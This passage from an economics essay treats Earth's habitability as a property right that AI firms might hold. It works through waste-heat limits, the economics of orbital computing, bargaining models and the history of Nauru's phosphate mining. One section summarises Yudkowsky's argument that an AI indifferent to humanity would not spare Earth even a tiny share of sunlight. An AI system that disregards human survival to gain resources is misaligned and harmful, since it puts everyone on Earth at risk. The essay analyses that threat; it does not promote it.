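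But Jones fitted his functions to Americans, and they don't work well for the very poor. With γ = 2, anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year has negative utility, which would mean they would rather be dead. Much of humanity lives on less than that and clearly doesn't feel that way. The estimates of acceptable risk may also be too high for people at every income. As Jones points out, his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is worse.

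### What people would pay for safety

At the same $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (Jones, 2025, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of around 0.3%.

How much people should spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if they care only about themselves. If they also place a modest value on future generations, the figure rises to 29.5%.

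Because nobody knows the true numbers, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. It was zero in about a third, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These amounts measure what people would pay to remove a small risk. Scaled up to certain death, they come to $10 million per person, which most people could never pay. An American who consumes $40,000 a year for another 40 years will consume only $1.6 million in total. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 16% risk would take all of it and leave her nothing to live on. For larger risks, her willingness to pay depends on what she owns and hardly at all on how much she wants to live.

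### Victims who cannot pay

According to Medema, the economist E. J. Mishan objected in 1965 that the value someone places on a right may depend on whether they already own it. A person who suffers from a factory's smoke may demand more to put up with it than she could pay to stop it, so the amount of smoke may depend on whether the law gives the right to her or to the factory.

Horowitz and McConnell similarly suggest that, with WTA at seven times WTP, roughly seven times as much land would stay undeveloped if the public owned the development rights as if it had to buy them. The ratio of acres would match the ratio of prices only if the profits from developing different plots were spread evenly from zero upwards. But public ownership of the rights would still keep more land undeveloped.

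Medema cites a more careful version of Coase's dismissal of wealth effects from the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who expects the invariance claim to hold approximately when the personal value of the right is not large compared with what the parties own. But for a person with no replacement habitat, habitability is worth more than everything she owns.

Walter Block considered the extreme case in 1977, a farmer with no money. *Toward a Clarification of the Block-Demsetz Debate on Psychic Income and Externalities* (Brooks, 2007) retells his example. The farmer loves her flower garden, which nobody else would pay for, and soot from a factory threatens to kill it. The garden survives if she has the right to clean air. But if the factory has the right to pollute, she can offer the owner only her enjoyment of the flowers, and the owner won't install a filter for that. She can't borrow the money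 either, because the garden earns nothing to repay a loan. Block concluded that Coase's theorem fails even when bargaining is free.

Harold Demsetz, an economist known for his work on property rights, replied that this was just another wealth effect. He accepted that the invariance claim fails, because the garden's survival depends on the law. But he thought the efficiency claim still held, because neither result leaves a deal that both sides would accept. Block answered that he was considering one farmer who had just lost her case and could not pay, not comparing two legal rules. The argument continued for over two decades, although in 1997 Demsetz refused to join "any future similar exercise in futility".

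Brooks thinks both men missed something. He agrees with Demsetz that one can't test Coase's theorem by looking at a single legal rule. He also finds it odd that a farmer with land should have no income, but points out that Block only needs her to have less than the filter costs. He disagrees with Demsetz about a garden already in bloom. If losing it would hurt the farmer by more than the cost of the filter, measured in money, he considers the loss inefficient. If there had never been a garden, she would lose nothing, and he would accept the result as efficient.

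Demsetz seems right about Pareto efficiency. Once the factory has the right to pollute, the farmer can't be helped without making the factory's owner worse off, because a filter would cost him money and bring him nothing in return. Brooks uses a different test, weighing the farmer's loss against the filter's cost. But his practical point doesn't depend on which test we use. He argues that her lack of money "does not make the psychic loss any less real", so policy analysts shouldn't assume that people who offer nothing have nothing to lose. Habitability is like the garden in bloom, because people already have it and would lose it. An economist who measured that loss only by what people could pay would put it at zero for the neighbour who needs his whole $100,000 to live.

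## Estimate what a habitable Earth costs the AI economy

If AI firms hold the habitability right, people can keep Earth habitable only by paying the firms at least what they would lose. That loss is the most the firms could earn by using the planet however they liked, minus the most they could earn while keeping it habitable.

The difference can be much smaller than the profit firms make on Earth, because they could do some of that work elsewhere. A factory that earns $100 million a year on the ground might earn $90 million in orbit. Its owner would lose only $10 million a year by moving, and would agree to move for any payment above that. So the price people would have to pay depends on how well the AI economy can do without Earth. It could be most of the firms' value while all their industry is on the ground, and a tiny fraction of it once they can use the whole solar system.

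### The heat limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Even a power station that emits no carbon dioxide gives off heat. An economy confined to Earth therefore can't increase its energy use forever without overheating the planet.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the figures needed to find the limit. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 when averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 238, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. People used 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2.1 × 10¹³ watts. This adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted.

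Suppose AI industry grew until its heat equalled 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That is 2.4 watts per square metre, or 59 times humanity's energy use in 2022. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth would warm until the heat going out again matched the heat coming in:

ΔT = T₀ · [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

Here Q is the added heat in watts per square metre and T₀ is Earth's average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). With Q at 2.4, the warming is 0.7 degrees.

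This is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations of industrial regions in 2100. For 1.2 watts of added heat, the formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The long-run effect could be larger still. Climate scientists commonly estimate that doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 degrees. If each watt of waste heat had the same effect, 2.4 watts would bring about 1.8 degrees.

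People could survive 2 degrees of warming, though it would do damage. Balbi and Lingam also consider three much higher thresholds. About 6 degrees might make the world's ecosystems collapse. At 12 degrees, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 degrees, Earth could start losing its water to space. The table applies their formula to each, starting from energy use in 2022.

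| Warming by the formula | Added heat (watts per m²) | Multiple of 2022 energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 degrees | 2.4 | 59 | 206 | 43 | 16 |
| 6 degrees | 20 | 510 | 315 | 65 | 24 |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 1,050 | 351 | 73 | 27 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 4,300 | 422 | 88 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam say energy use has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1800, though their figures for 1800 and 2022 imply closer to 1.5%. At that pace, waste heat is a problem for the distant future. But an economy in which robots build power stations and more robots might grow much faster. If its energy use doubled every year, it would go from the 1% mark to 12 degrees of warming in about four years.

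With fast growth, the dates hardly depend on the details of the climate. If feedbacks made the warming two and a half times as large, the 12-degree threshold would arrive roughly 46 years sooner at 2% growth, but only three or four years sooner at 30%. If firms learned to do the same work with a tenth of the energy, that would delay the dates by only about nine years at 30% growth.

### Why the source of energy matters

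Coal and uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat for the planet. Fusion also adds new heat, as does sunlight that mirrors or panels in space send down to the ground. Most of the light that a solar panel on the ground collects would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space.

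A perfect solar panel would reflect nothing and turn all the light into useful power. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, while a source such as fusion would add a full watt.

Real panels turn only about a quarter of the light into electricity. A black panel with that efficiency, on ground as reflective as the planet's average, would add about 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. That is well below the 3 watts from a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity, but no better than efficient power beaming from space. The panel would add less heat over dark forest or sea, which reflect little light.

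Solar panels also take up land. To supply 59 times current energy use, panels with 25% efficiency would have to cover at least 14 million square kilometres, nearly a tenth of Earth's land, even without clouds. Some of that could be desert. But an AI economy that kept growing on ground solar would compete with farming for land, even if it stayed below the heat limit.

### What the heat limit would cost the firms

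A limit on waste heat costs AI firms nothing until they get near it, and then the cost rises quickly. Suppose the limit is 1% of absorbed sunlight, the firms would otherwise grow by 30% a year, and profit is proportional to energy use. The firms would reach the limit after about 16 years. Less than three years later, it would cost them half of the profit they could have made, and ten years after they reached it, 93%.

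Profit probably wouldn't rise in proportion to energy use, because firms would use the first watts for their most valuable work. If profit grew with the square root of energy use, the two losses would be 29% and 73%.

The firms might also get around the limit by putting a sunshade in space. Blocking 1% of sunlight would roughly cancel the added heat. People would then have to pay the firms at most the cost of the shade, plus the value of any solar power the firms lost because of it. But a shade works less well as industry grows, because cancelling the heat at the 12-degree threshold would mean blocking about 18% of sunlight, which crops also need.

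Or the firms could move their growth off the planet, in which case the limit would delay them instead of stopping them. The sooner they could leave, the less they would charge to spare the Earth. If they valued a dollar next year at 10% less than a dollar now, waiting one year would cost them 10% of the value of their future profits, and waiting five years about 40%. This assumes they could expand in space just as fast after the delay.

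### Earth's share of the Sun

Some firms already talk about industry on the scale of the solar system. When SpaceX applied to launch data centres into orbit, it described them as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, licenses American satellites.)

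Such an economy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. To leave Earth its daylight, the firms would have to leave a gap. We can work out how much energy they would give up, because sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere and Earth blocks a small disc of it. If Earth's radius is R and its distance from the Sun is d, its share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

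This is about one part in 2.2 billion. For a family with $1 million, the same share of wealth would be about a twentieth of a cent.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Earth's small share of sunlight doesn't mean AIs would leave it alone. Many people find the small share reassuring, since firms with the rest of the Sun's output would seem to lose little by giving it up. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation), compares Earth's sunlight to $77.18 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

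Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that doesn't care about anything on Earth would have no reason of its own to leave the gap, since it would be slightly better off without it. We couldn't count on random generosity either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible causes.

Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI system were content with less than all the sunlight, companies would treat it as a failure and build a more profitable one, and that if one company stopped, others would carry on. An unambitious system might also build ambitious ones to do its work. This part of the argument is less certain, since it depends on what kinds of AI people build and whether governments restrain them. But it isn't needed for the point about Arnault, which is that even a tiny cost is a reason not to do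 something when there is no reason to do it.

### Paying for Earth instead of asking for it

The argument is a persuasive reply to people who expect charity. But Arnault would sell something worth $77 to him for $100. AI firms that respected property would likewise leave the gap if people paid them more than the sunlight was worth to them, even if the firms didn't care about anyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could earn enough by selling things to AI systems. But people who already owned shares, land or computers could pay the price out of what they had, as long as nobody could take it from them.

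How much would they need to own? Let W be what all wealth, human and AI, would be worth if the firms could use every resource. Let h be the human share of it, e the fraction of value lost by keeping Earth habitable, and N the amount people need for food and other necessities. Suppose that keeping Earth habitable reduces everyone's wealth by the same fraction e. People would then have h(1 − e)W, and the AI firms would have lost (1 − h)eW. People could make up that loss and still live if

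h(1 − e)W − N ≥ (1 − h)eW

The term heW appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

h ≥ e + N/W

So people can afford a habitable Earth if their share of all wealth at least equals the share of value that habitability costs plus the share they need to live on (N/W). Their absolute wealth matters only through N/W, which becomes very small in a rich economy.

| Situation | Share of all value lost by keeping Earth habitable |
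|---|---|
| Industry on Earth, below the heat limit | None |
| Industry on Earth, with a five-year wait before it can expand into space | About 40% |
| Industry on Earth, ten years past the limit with no way to leave | 93% |
| Industry across the solar system, measured by sunlight | 0.000000045% |

During the five-year wait, people would need to own a share of the world's wealth nearly a billion times as large as the share they would need once industry had spread across the solar system. In the earlier illustration, where people consume 3% of their wealth a year and AI firms reinvest everything, people's share of wealth would take nearly 800 years to fall below Earth's share of sunlight.

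The dangerous period is therefore when AI industry is large enough to overheat the Earth but can't yet leave it. If industry moves into space while people still own much of the world's capital, the price falls before they become too poor to pay it. If AI firms come to own nearly everything first, people will face the highest price with very little money. They also couldn't wait for the price to fall, because cheap sunlight would be no use to them once the Earth was uninhabitable.

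### Why Earth's share may be larger

Sunlight is the measure most favourable to people. Earth has a larger share of the planets' mass, about 0.2%, and about half the mass of the four rocky ones, which have most of the easily reached metal. If firms wanted Earth mainly as raw material, people might need 0.2% of all wealth to save it, or far more if the firms had no use for the gas giants. In the same illustration, the human share would fall below 0.2% after about 280 years. But firms could mine some of the crust without making Earth uninhabitable, so they wouldn't lose all its material by sparing it.

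A gap in the collectors might not be enough to keep Earth habitable either. Collectors close to the Sun would have to get rid of as much energy as they absorbed. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive nearly as much heat from them as it now receives from the Sun, on top of the daylight through the gap. The firms would have to point their radiators away from Earth, and people would have to pay for that as well.

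If the firms had to satisfy people, they might find it cheaper to offer them a replacement habitat than to keep Earth habitable. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more, because crops store only about 1% of the light they receive, but the total would still be a small fraction of Earth's sunlight.

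### Computing in orbit in 2026

Companies have started to test computers in orbit. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud became the first to run an Nvidia H100, a chip used in AI data centres, in orbit (Quartz, 2026). On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips, which can run for about 15 minutes before they need to cool down (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Google received its first AI response from the satellite later that month (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a much larger system, with 72 chips, in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*).

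The plans are far bigger than the tests. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's application for up to one million data-centre satellites. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

Companies are making these plans because they want steady sunlight and shorter waits for permits and grid connections. Some also face growing opposition from people who live near their data centres. Waste heat on Earth is not the motive, since forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030, about one part in 12,000 of the 1% heat limit.

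Whether orbit lowers the value of Earth to these companies depends on what it costs. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by a research organisation, estimates the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion of computer hardware in every case:

| Location | Launch cost per kilogram | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | None | $37.6 billion |
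| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | None | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

If launches cost $250 per kilogram, a firm would lose $11.4 billion by putting a gigawatt in orbit instead of using the cheapest site on Earth. People would have to pay it at least that much to move. If launches cost $100 per kilogram and the equipment were somewhat lighter, orbit would be $1.8 billion cheaper, and the firm would move there without being paid.

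Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought's launch figures imply roughly 41,000 tonnes of equipment per gigawatt, so launching a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $60 billion, and the whole project would cost nearly three times as much as one on Earth. Google's head of data centre energy said that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. A gap that wide seems unlikely if the chips cost the same in both places, unless the equipment is far heavier or fails far sooner than Forethought assumes.

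Launch costs depend mainly on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought estimates that launching would cost about $93 per kilogram if SpaceX could fly each of Starship's two stages ten times. By early 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but not the upper stage. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Data centers dans l'espace* that Google estimates Starship must fly about 1,800 times before data centres in space become viable.

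Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but thinks that most new computing could go there during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031. Cooling is a smaller obstacle than many people assume, at 2% to 5% of the total cost. Repairs are harder because nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that a data centre there would lose about 9% of its computing power each year.

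Even cheap orbital computing would only partly free the AI economy from Earth. Slow links between satellites would probably limit them at first to running trained AI models, while companies keep training new ones on the ground. Companies would also still make the chips, solar panels and rockets on Earth. More computing in orbit would increase demand for these products, so for a while it could make Earth's land, water and metals more valuable to AI firms. The price of a habitable Earth would fall much further once factories in space could build most of what they needed, including more factories.

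Satellites in low orbit also affect Earth. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, asked the FCC to review the environmental effects of so many launches and so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC replied that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction, which leaves open whether SpaceX would have to pay anyone for those effects.

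## Work out the outcome under each assignment of rights

Suppose that humans own $100 trillion, say, and need $20 trillion of it to live, and that AI firms would gain $500 trillion by making Earth uninhabitable. Assume for now that humanity negotiates as a single party, negotiating costs nothing, everyone keeps their promises and no replacement habitat exists.

If humans hold the habitability right, the firms can offer up to 500 for it. Humans turn this down because they would be dead and couldn't spend the money, so Earth stays habitable. If the firms hold the right, they want at least 500 to leave Earth habitable. Humans can offer only 80, since they would die without the other 20, so the firms refuse and Earth becomes uninhabitable.

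### Why both outcomes are efficient

When humans hold the right, the firms could gain 500 only by ending habitability, which would kill the humans no matter how much the firms paid them. When the firms hold the right, keeping Earth habitable would save the humans but cost the firms 500. Humans could pay them at most 80, leaving the firms at least 420 worse off. So the outcome where everyone lives and the outcome where everyone dies are both Pareto-efficient, as they were for Gates and Fred in the desert.

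This may seem to conflict with Coase's result, which has a formal proof that the assignment of the right makes no difference. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) give a short version in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*. It assumes that each side's utility is its money plus the value it places on the disputed activity. The two sides then agree on whatever makes the sum of those values largest, whoever holds the right.

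Suppose that humans value habitability at 1,000 in this sense. The sum is then 1,000 if Earth stays habitable and 500 if it doesn't, so by the proof Earth should stay habitable under either assignment. If the firms hold the right, that outcome requires humans to pay them at least 500. These humans own only 100, so they can't pay, and the proof doesn't apply because it assumes that there are no wealth effects.

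### What happens as the firms' gain grows

Let G be the firms' gain from ending habitability. If humans hold the right, they sell it only when G is more than their willingness to accept (WTA). If the firms hold it, humans can buy it only when G is less than their willingness to pay (WTP). So the invariance claim fails, and both outcomes are efficient, whenever

WTP < G < WTA

In the example, WTP is 80 and WTA has no upper limit.

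| Firms' gain | If humans hold the right | If AI firms hold the right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Earth stays habitable and humans keep their 100 | Earth stays habitable and humans pay between 50 and 80 |
| 500 | Earth stays habitable and humans keep their 100 | Habitability ends and humans die |
| 50,000 | Earth stays habitable and humans keep their 100 | Habitability ends and humans die |

Once the gain passes 80, further growth changes nothing under either assignment. However rich the AI economy becomes, it can't buy Earth from people who own the right and have nowhere else to go. But if the firms own the right, they keep it once their gain exceeds what people can spare.

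Human wealth may grow too. Suppose the firms' gain starts at 50 and grows by 10% a year, while human wealth starts at 100 and grows by 5%, and people's necessities still cost 20. Humans could then afford to buy the right during the first 12 years, but not after. Even this may be too hopeful, because firms that expected their gain to grow would hold out for a higher price from the start.

Humans would face another problem if the firms would get people's property once everyone was dead. An offer of 80 would be worthless to the firms, because they could refuse it and collect the whole 100. Humans couldn't buy a habitable Earth even if the firms had no other use for the planet. To make their offer worth something, humans would have to arrange in advance for someone other than those firms to inherit the property.

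### Adding a replacement habitat

Now suppose a replacement habitat costs 300 and people would like it as much as Earth. Humans who hold the right will sell it for anything above 300, and the firms will pay anything below 500. If they agree on 400, humans spend 300 on the new habitat and end up with 200 instead of 100. The firms gain 500 and pay 400, so they come out 100 ahead.

If the firms hold the right, the humans still have only 80 to spend. That isn't enough to buy either Earth or the replacement, so the firms end habitability and the humans die.

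| Firms' gain | If humans hold the right | If AI firms hold the right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Humans stay on Earth | Humans pay to stay on Earth |
| Between 80 and 300 | Humans stay on Earth | Humans die |
| Above 300 | Humans sell Earth and move | Humans die |

When the gain is above 300, the firms use up Earth under either assignment. Anyone who looked only at the planet would conclude that the invariance claim was true and that it didn't matter who held the right. But humans live only if they held the right and the firms paid them for it. (Strictly speaking, the invariance claim still fails for the economy as a whole, because 300 worth of resources goes into a habitat in one case and to some other use in the other.)

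A cheaper habitat would help people without the right only if they could afford it. Cutting the cost from 300 to 100 would save none of them, but a further cut to 80 would save everyone if they pooled their money. If it cost 60, humans would survive under either assignment, and the right would affect only how rich they were. They would have 40 left after paying for the habitat from their own money without the right, and between 100 and 540 with it, depending on the price they got for Earth.

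### How the two sides would split the gains

If the habitat costs 300 and the firms gain 500, a sale creates a total gain of 200. Any price between 300 and 500 leaves both sides better off. Coase's result doesn't determine which price they will choose, but economists have two standard models for that choice.

In John Nash's 1950 model, the two sides settle on the price that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over having no deal. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to both sides, they split the 200 equally and the price is 400.

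But people usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Suppose they have the utility function that Jones used with γ = 2, while the firms value every dollar equally. If humans start with wealth w and end with x, the product is

(1/w − 1/x) · (w + 200 − x)

This is largest when x = √(w(w + 200)), which gives the following split:

| Human wealth at the start | Humans' part of the 200 | Firms' part of the 200 |
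|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53 | 147 |
| 100 | 73 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 105 |

Poorer people get less because the first part of the payment matters so much to them that they accept a low price to be sure of getting it. Risk aversion has the same effect, since a cautious seller won't risk losing the deal by asking for more. With logarithmic utility, which makes people less risk-averse, humans who start with 100 would get 85 instead of 73.

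Ariel Rubinstein's model, from 1982, is about impatience. The two sides take turns to make offers, and every refusal delays the deal. If the offers follow one another quickly, humans get this fraction of the gain:

(firms' cost of waiting) / (firms' cost of waiting + humans' cost of waiting)

For example, if a year's delay reduces the value of the deal by 4% for humans and 1% for the firms, humans get a fifth of the 200, or 40.

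Poor people are often in a hurry to make a deal, like Krier's farmer, but humans bargaining over habitability may be an exception. If they hold the right, they can go on living on Earth while the talks continue, whereas a fast-growing firm loses a lot by waiting. If a year's delay made the gain from a deal worth 12% less to the firms and 4% less to humans, humans would get three quarters of it. But if the firms held the right and could start using up the planet tomorrow, humans would be the ones in a hurry.

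Humans would also do badly if they had to buy the right. Suppose the firms hold it and would gain only 50 from using it, so the price could be anywhere from 50 to 80. In Nash's model, with Jones's utility function scaled so that 100 is the average American's level, humans would pay 73 and have 27 left. Earth would stay habitable, as it would if humans held the right, but humans would have lost nearly three quarters of their wealth. If the firms then found another profitable activity that would end habitability, and had the right to do it, humans could offer them only 7 to refrain.

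All of this assumes the two sides reach a deal. Coase thought people would generally agree on a reasonable way to divide a gain. Medema contrasts this with the economist Robert Cooter's "Hobbes theorem", which holds that they never will. Medema concludes that Coase's theorem needs perfect information, because people who can hide what they would accept have a reason to bluff. He also describes McKelvey and Page's finding that when the parties have private information, even the best possible bargain is biased towards whoever holds the right, so there is too much pollution if polluters hold it and too little if their victims do.

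Humans would still have Earth after failed talks if they held the habitability right, but they would go extinct if the firms held it. For example, firms that stood to gain 50 might demand 90 because they wrongly believed that humans owned 150. Humans would have only 80 to spare, and they would die if they couldn't prove it.

### Nauru under both assignments

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, gives some idea of how a sale might work. (The country changed its name to Naoero in 2026; ABC News, *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero*, 2026.) Its people lost much of their land to mining for phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser, first while foreign governments controlled the deposits and then while Nauruans did. The mining removes the ground between pillars of coral and leaves land that nobody can farm.

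Until the late 1960s, Nauru's phosphate mine belonged to the British Phosphate Commissioners, who acted for Australia, Britain and New Zealand. The United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965) records that they had fully or partly mined 1,280 of the island's 5,263 acres by then and had another 2,246 left to mine. Australia maintained that the Commissioners owned the deposits, though not the land around them. The Commissioners sold the phosphate cheaply to farmers in the three countries. Hughes's *From Riches to Rags* reports that Australian farmers paid a third of the world price in 1963.

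Nauruans received royalties of 3 shillings and 8 pence a ton, and the Commissioners paid about 11 shillings more to run the island's administration. In 1964, Nauruan leaders asked for royalties of 20 shillings, then came down to 14 shillings and 8 pence. Australia offered 7 shillings, and the talks failed. The Nauruans wanted slower mining to make the deposits last, while Australia proposed to speed it up. Because the Nauruans didn't hold the right, the mining continued while they waited, and they didn't get the advantage that patience should bring in Rubinstein's model.

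Nauru became independent in 1968, took over the mine and kept mining. More than 35 million tonnes had left the island before independence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. By Hughes's figures, Nauru exported another 43 million between 1968 and 2001. As in the example with a replacement habitat, the land went to the same use whoever held the right, but the holder got the money. This isn't a clean test, because by 1968 the island's whole economy depended on phosphate. Nauruans might have chosen differently if they had owned the deposits before mining began.

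### Losing the payment

In the 1970s, Nauru's income per person was second only to Saudi Arabia's. Hughes, an economist who helped the Nauruans negotiate in 1963, estimates that Nauru's exports after independence were worth about A$3.6 billion in 2000 prices. She calculates that if Nauru had saved half of its export earnings at a 7% annual return, it would have had more than $8 billion. By 2004, its communal funds were worth $30 million at best.

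The Cove puts the peak value of Nauru's national phosphate trust at more than A$1.7 billion. A document listed by the regional environment agency SPREP traces the decline to about 1988, when phosphate prices began to fall. The government drew on its reserves instead of cutting its spending to match, and the trust's managers apparently invested very badly. *Nauru's unorthodox money-making schemes are a 'riches to rags to riches' story* (Dingwall, 2025) describes one government venture, a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci's love affair with the Mona Lisa, which closed within a month and lost millions of dollars.

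Hughes blames the decision to put most of the money into communal funds instead of paying it to families. She accepts that some families would have wasted their money too, but no single mistake could have lost so much of it. That seems plausible, though Nauru offers no comparison that would test it.

In the example, a price of 400 saves people only if they still have 300 when they need the new habitat. Nauru held its money for decades and lost nearly all of it. People who sold a habitable Earth would therefore be safer if they asked the firms for a finished habitat instead of cash, and moved in before giving up the planet.

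### Refusing a replacement

In the early 1960s, almost everyone involved expected the Nauruans to leave once the phosphate ran out. Australia offered them Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. McAdam (2016), in *How the entire nation of Nauru almost moved to Queensland*, puts the cost of the plan at £10 million, or about A$274 million in 2016 money. That was roughly A$103,000 for each of the 2,661 Nauruans. They would have owned the land outright, and the three governments would have paid for housing, water, electricity, and new farming and fishing businesses.

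According to the United Nations mission, the Nauruan leaders agreed that Curtis Island was generally suitable. They turned it down in 1964 because they wanted to live there as an independent nation, and Australia would accept them only as Australian citizens with a local council. McAdam writes that many Nauruans also saw the offer as a cheap alternative to repairing their own island. Hughes adds that people in Brisbane had made racist remarks to the visiting delegation. When an Australian minister suggested relocation again in 2003, Nauru was bankrupt, but its president refused in order to preserve the country's identity and culture.

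People may refuse a replacement habitat even if it has good air, water, land and houses. If they also insist on governing themselves, an estimate of the 300 that counts only construction costs would be too low. The Nauruans had told Australia what terms they wanted, so their refusal of Curtis Island doesn't show that they would have rejected every offer. They could also stay on Nauru's coast and live on imported food, so they weren't choosing between Curtis Island and death.

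### Payment after the damage

Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989 (*Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru*), and the two countries settled in 1993. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (PacLII), Australia promised A$57 million within about a year and another A$50 million over 20 years, adjusted for inflation. It didn't accept responsibility for restoring the land mined before July 1967. Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand over the mining.

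The settlement comes to about A$3 per tonne shipped before independence. Nauru earned an average of A$82 per tonne on the phosphate it sold for itself. The comparison is rough, because the A$82 is in 2000 prices and doesn't subtract the cost of mining, and because Nauruans had already received some royalties on the earlier tonnes. Even so, they received far more per tonne when they owned the phosphate than when they had to sue over it.

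About 12,000 people live in Nauru. Engineering News' *Unsustainable use of revenue from once booming phosphate sector haunting Nauru* reports severe damage to about 80% of its surface. The IMF's *Republic of Nauru 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) describes the country as fully dependent on imports. Almost two thirds of the government's revenue comes from a centre where Nauru holds asylum seekers for Australia. Nauruans could stay after losing most of their land because they could import what the island no longer produced. If AI firms used up the whole Earth, people would have nowhere to import from.

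## Apply the Kaldor and Hicks tests

Both a habitable and an uninhabitable Earth were Pareto-efficient in the example, so we can't use Pareto efficiency to choose between them. Economists in the 1930s had the same problem with much smaller questions, and Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test to settle them. The two tests give opposite results when firms would gain $500 trillion by ending habitability, humans can pay $80 trillion to keep it, and nothing can replace Earth.

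### Why economists wanted a test

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Bread became cheaper and landowners lost money. Economists had long supported free trade in grain, but by the 1930s they were no longer sure how to justify it. Arthur Pigou and others in the Cambridge tradition added up everyone's satisfaction, assuming that people have a similar capacity for it. Lionel Robbins objected in 1932 that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's, so any such sum is a value judgement and not science.

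HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts Roy Harrod's objection. He argued that nearly every policy harms someone, so if economists couldn't weigh one person's loss against another's gain, they couldn't recommend anything, including the repeal of the Corn Laws. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the difficulty to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles.

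In a short 1939 note, Kaldor proposed comparing sums of money instead of satisfaction. An economist only had to show that the people who gained from a reform could fully compensate those who lost and still come out ahead. Kaldor thought politicians should decide whether the losers were actually compensated.

### The two tests and their answers

A change passes Kaldor's test if the gainers would pay more for it than the losers would accept to put up with it. It passes Hicks's test if the losers couldn't pay the gainers enough to give it up. (Hicks's 1939 article used Kaldor's version. The version that now carries his name came a little later.)

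In the example, destroying habitability fails Kaldor's test because no payment would compensate people who were dead, but it passes Hicks's test because humans couldn't outbid the firms.

We can also run the tests in the other direction. Suppose the firms hold the right and are about to use up the planet. The proposed change is now to save it, and humans are the gainers.

| Proposed change | Kaldor's test | Hicks's test |
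|---|---|---|
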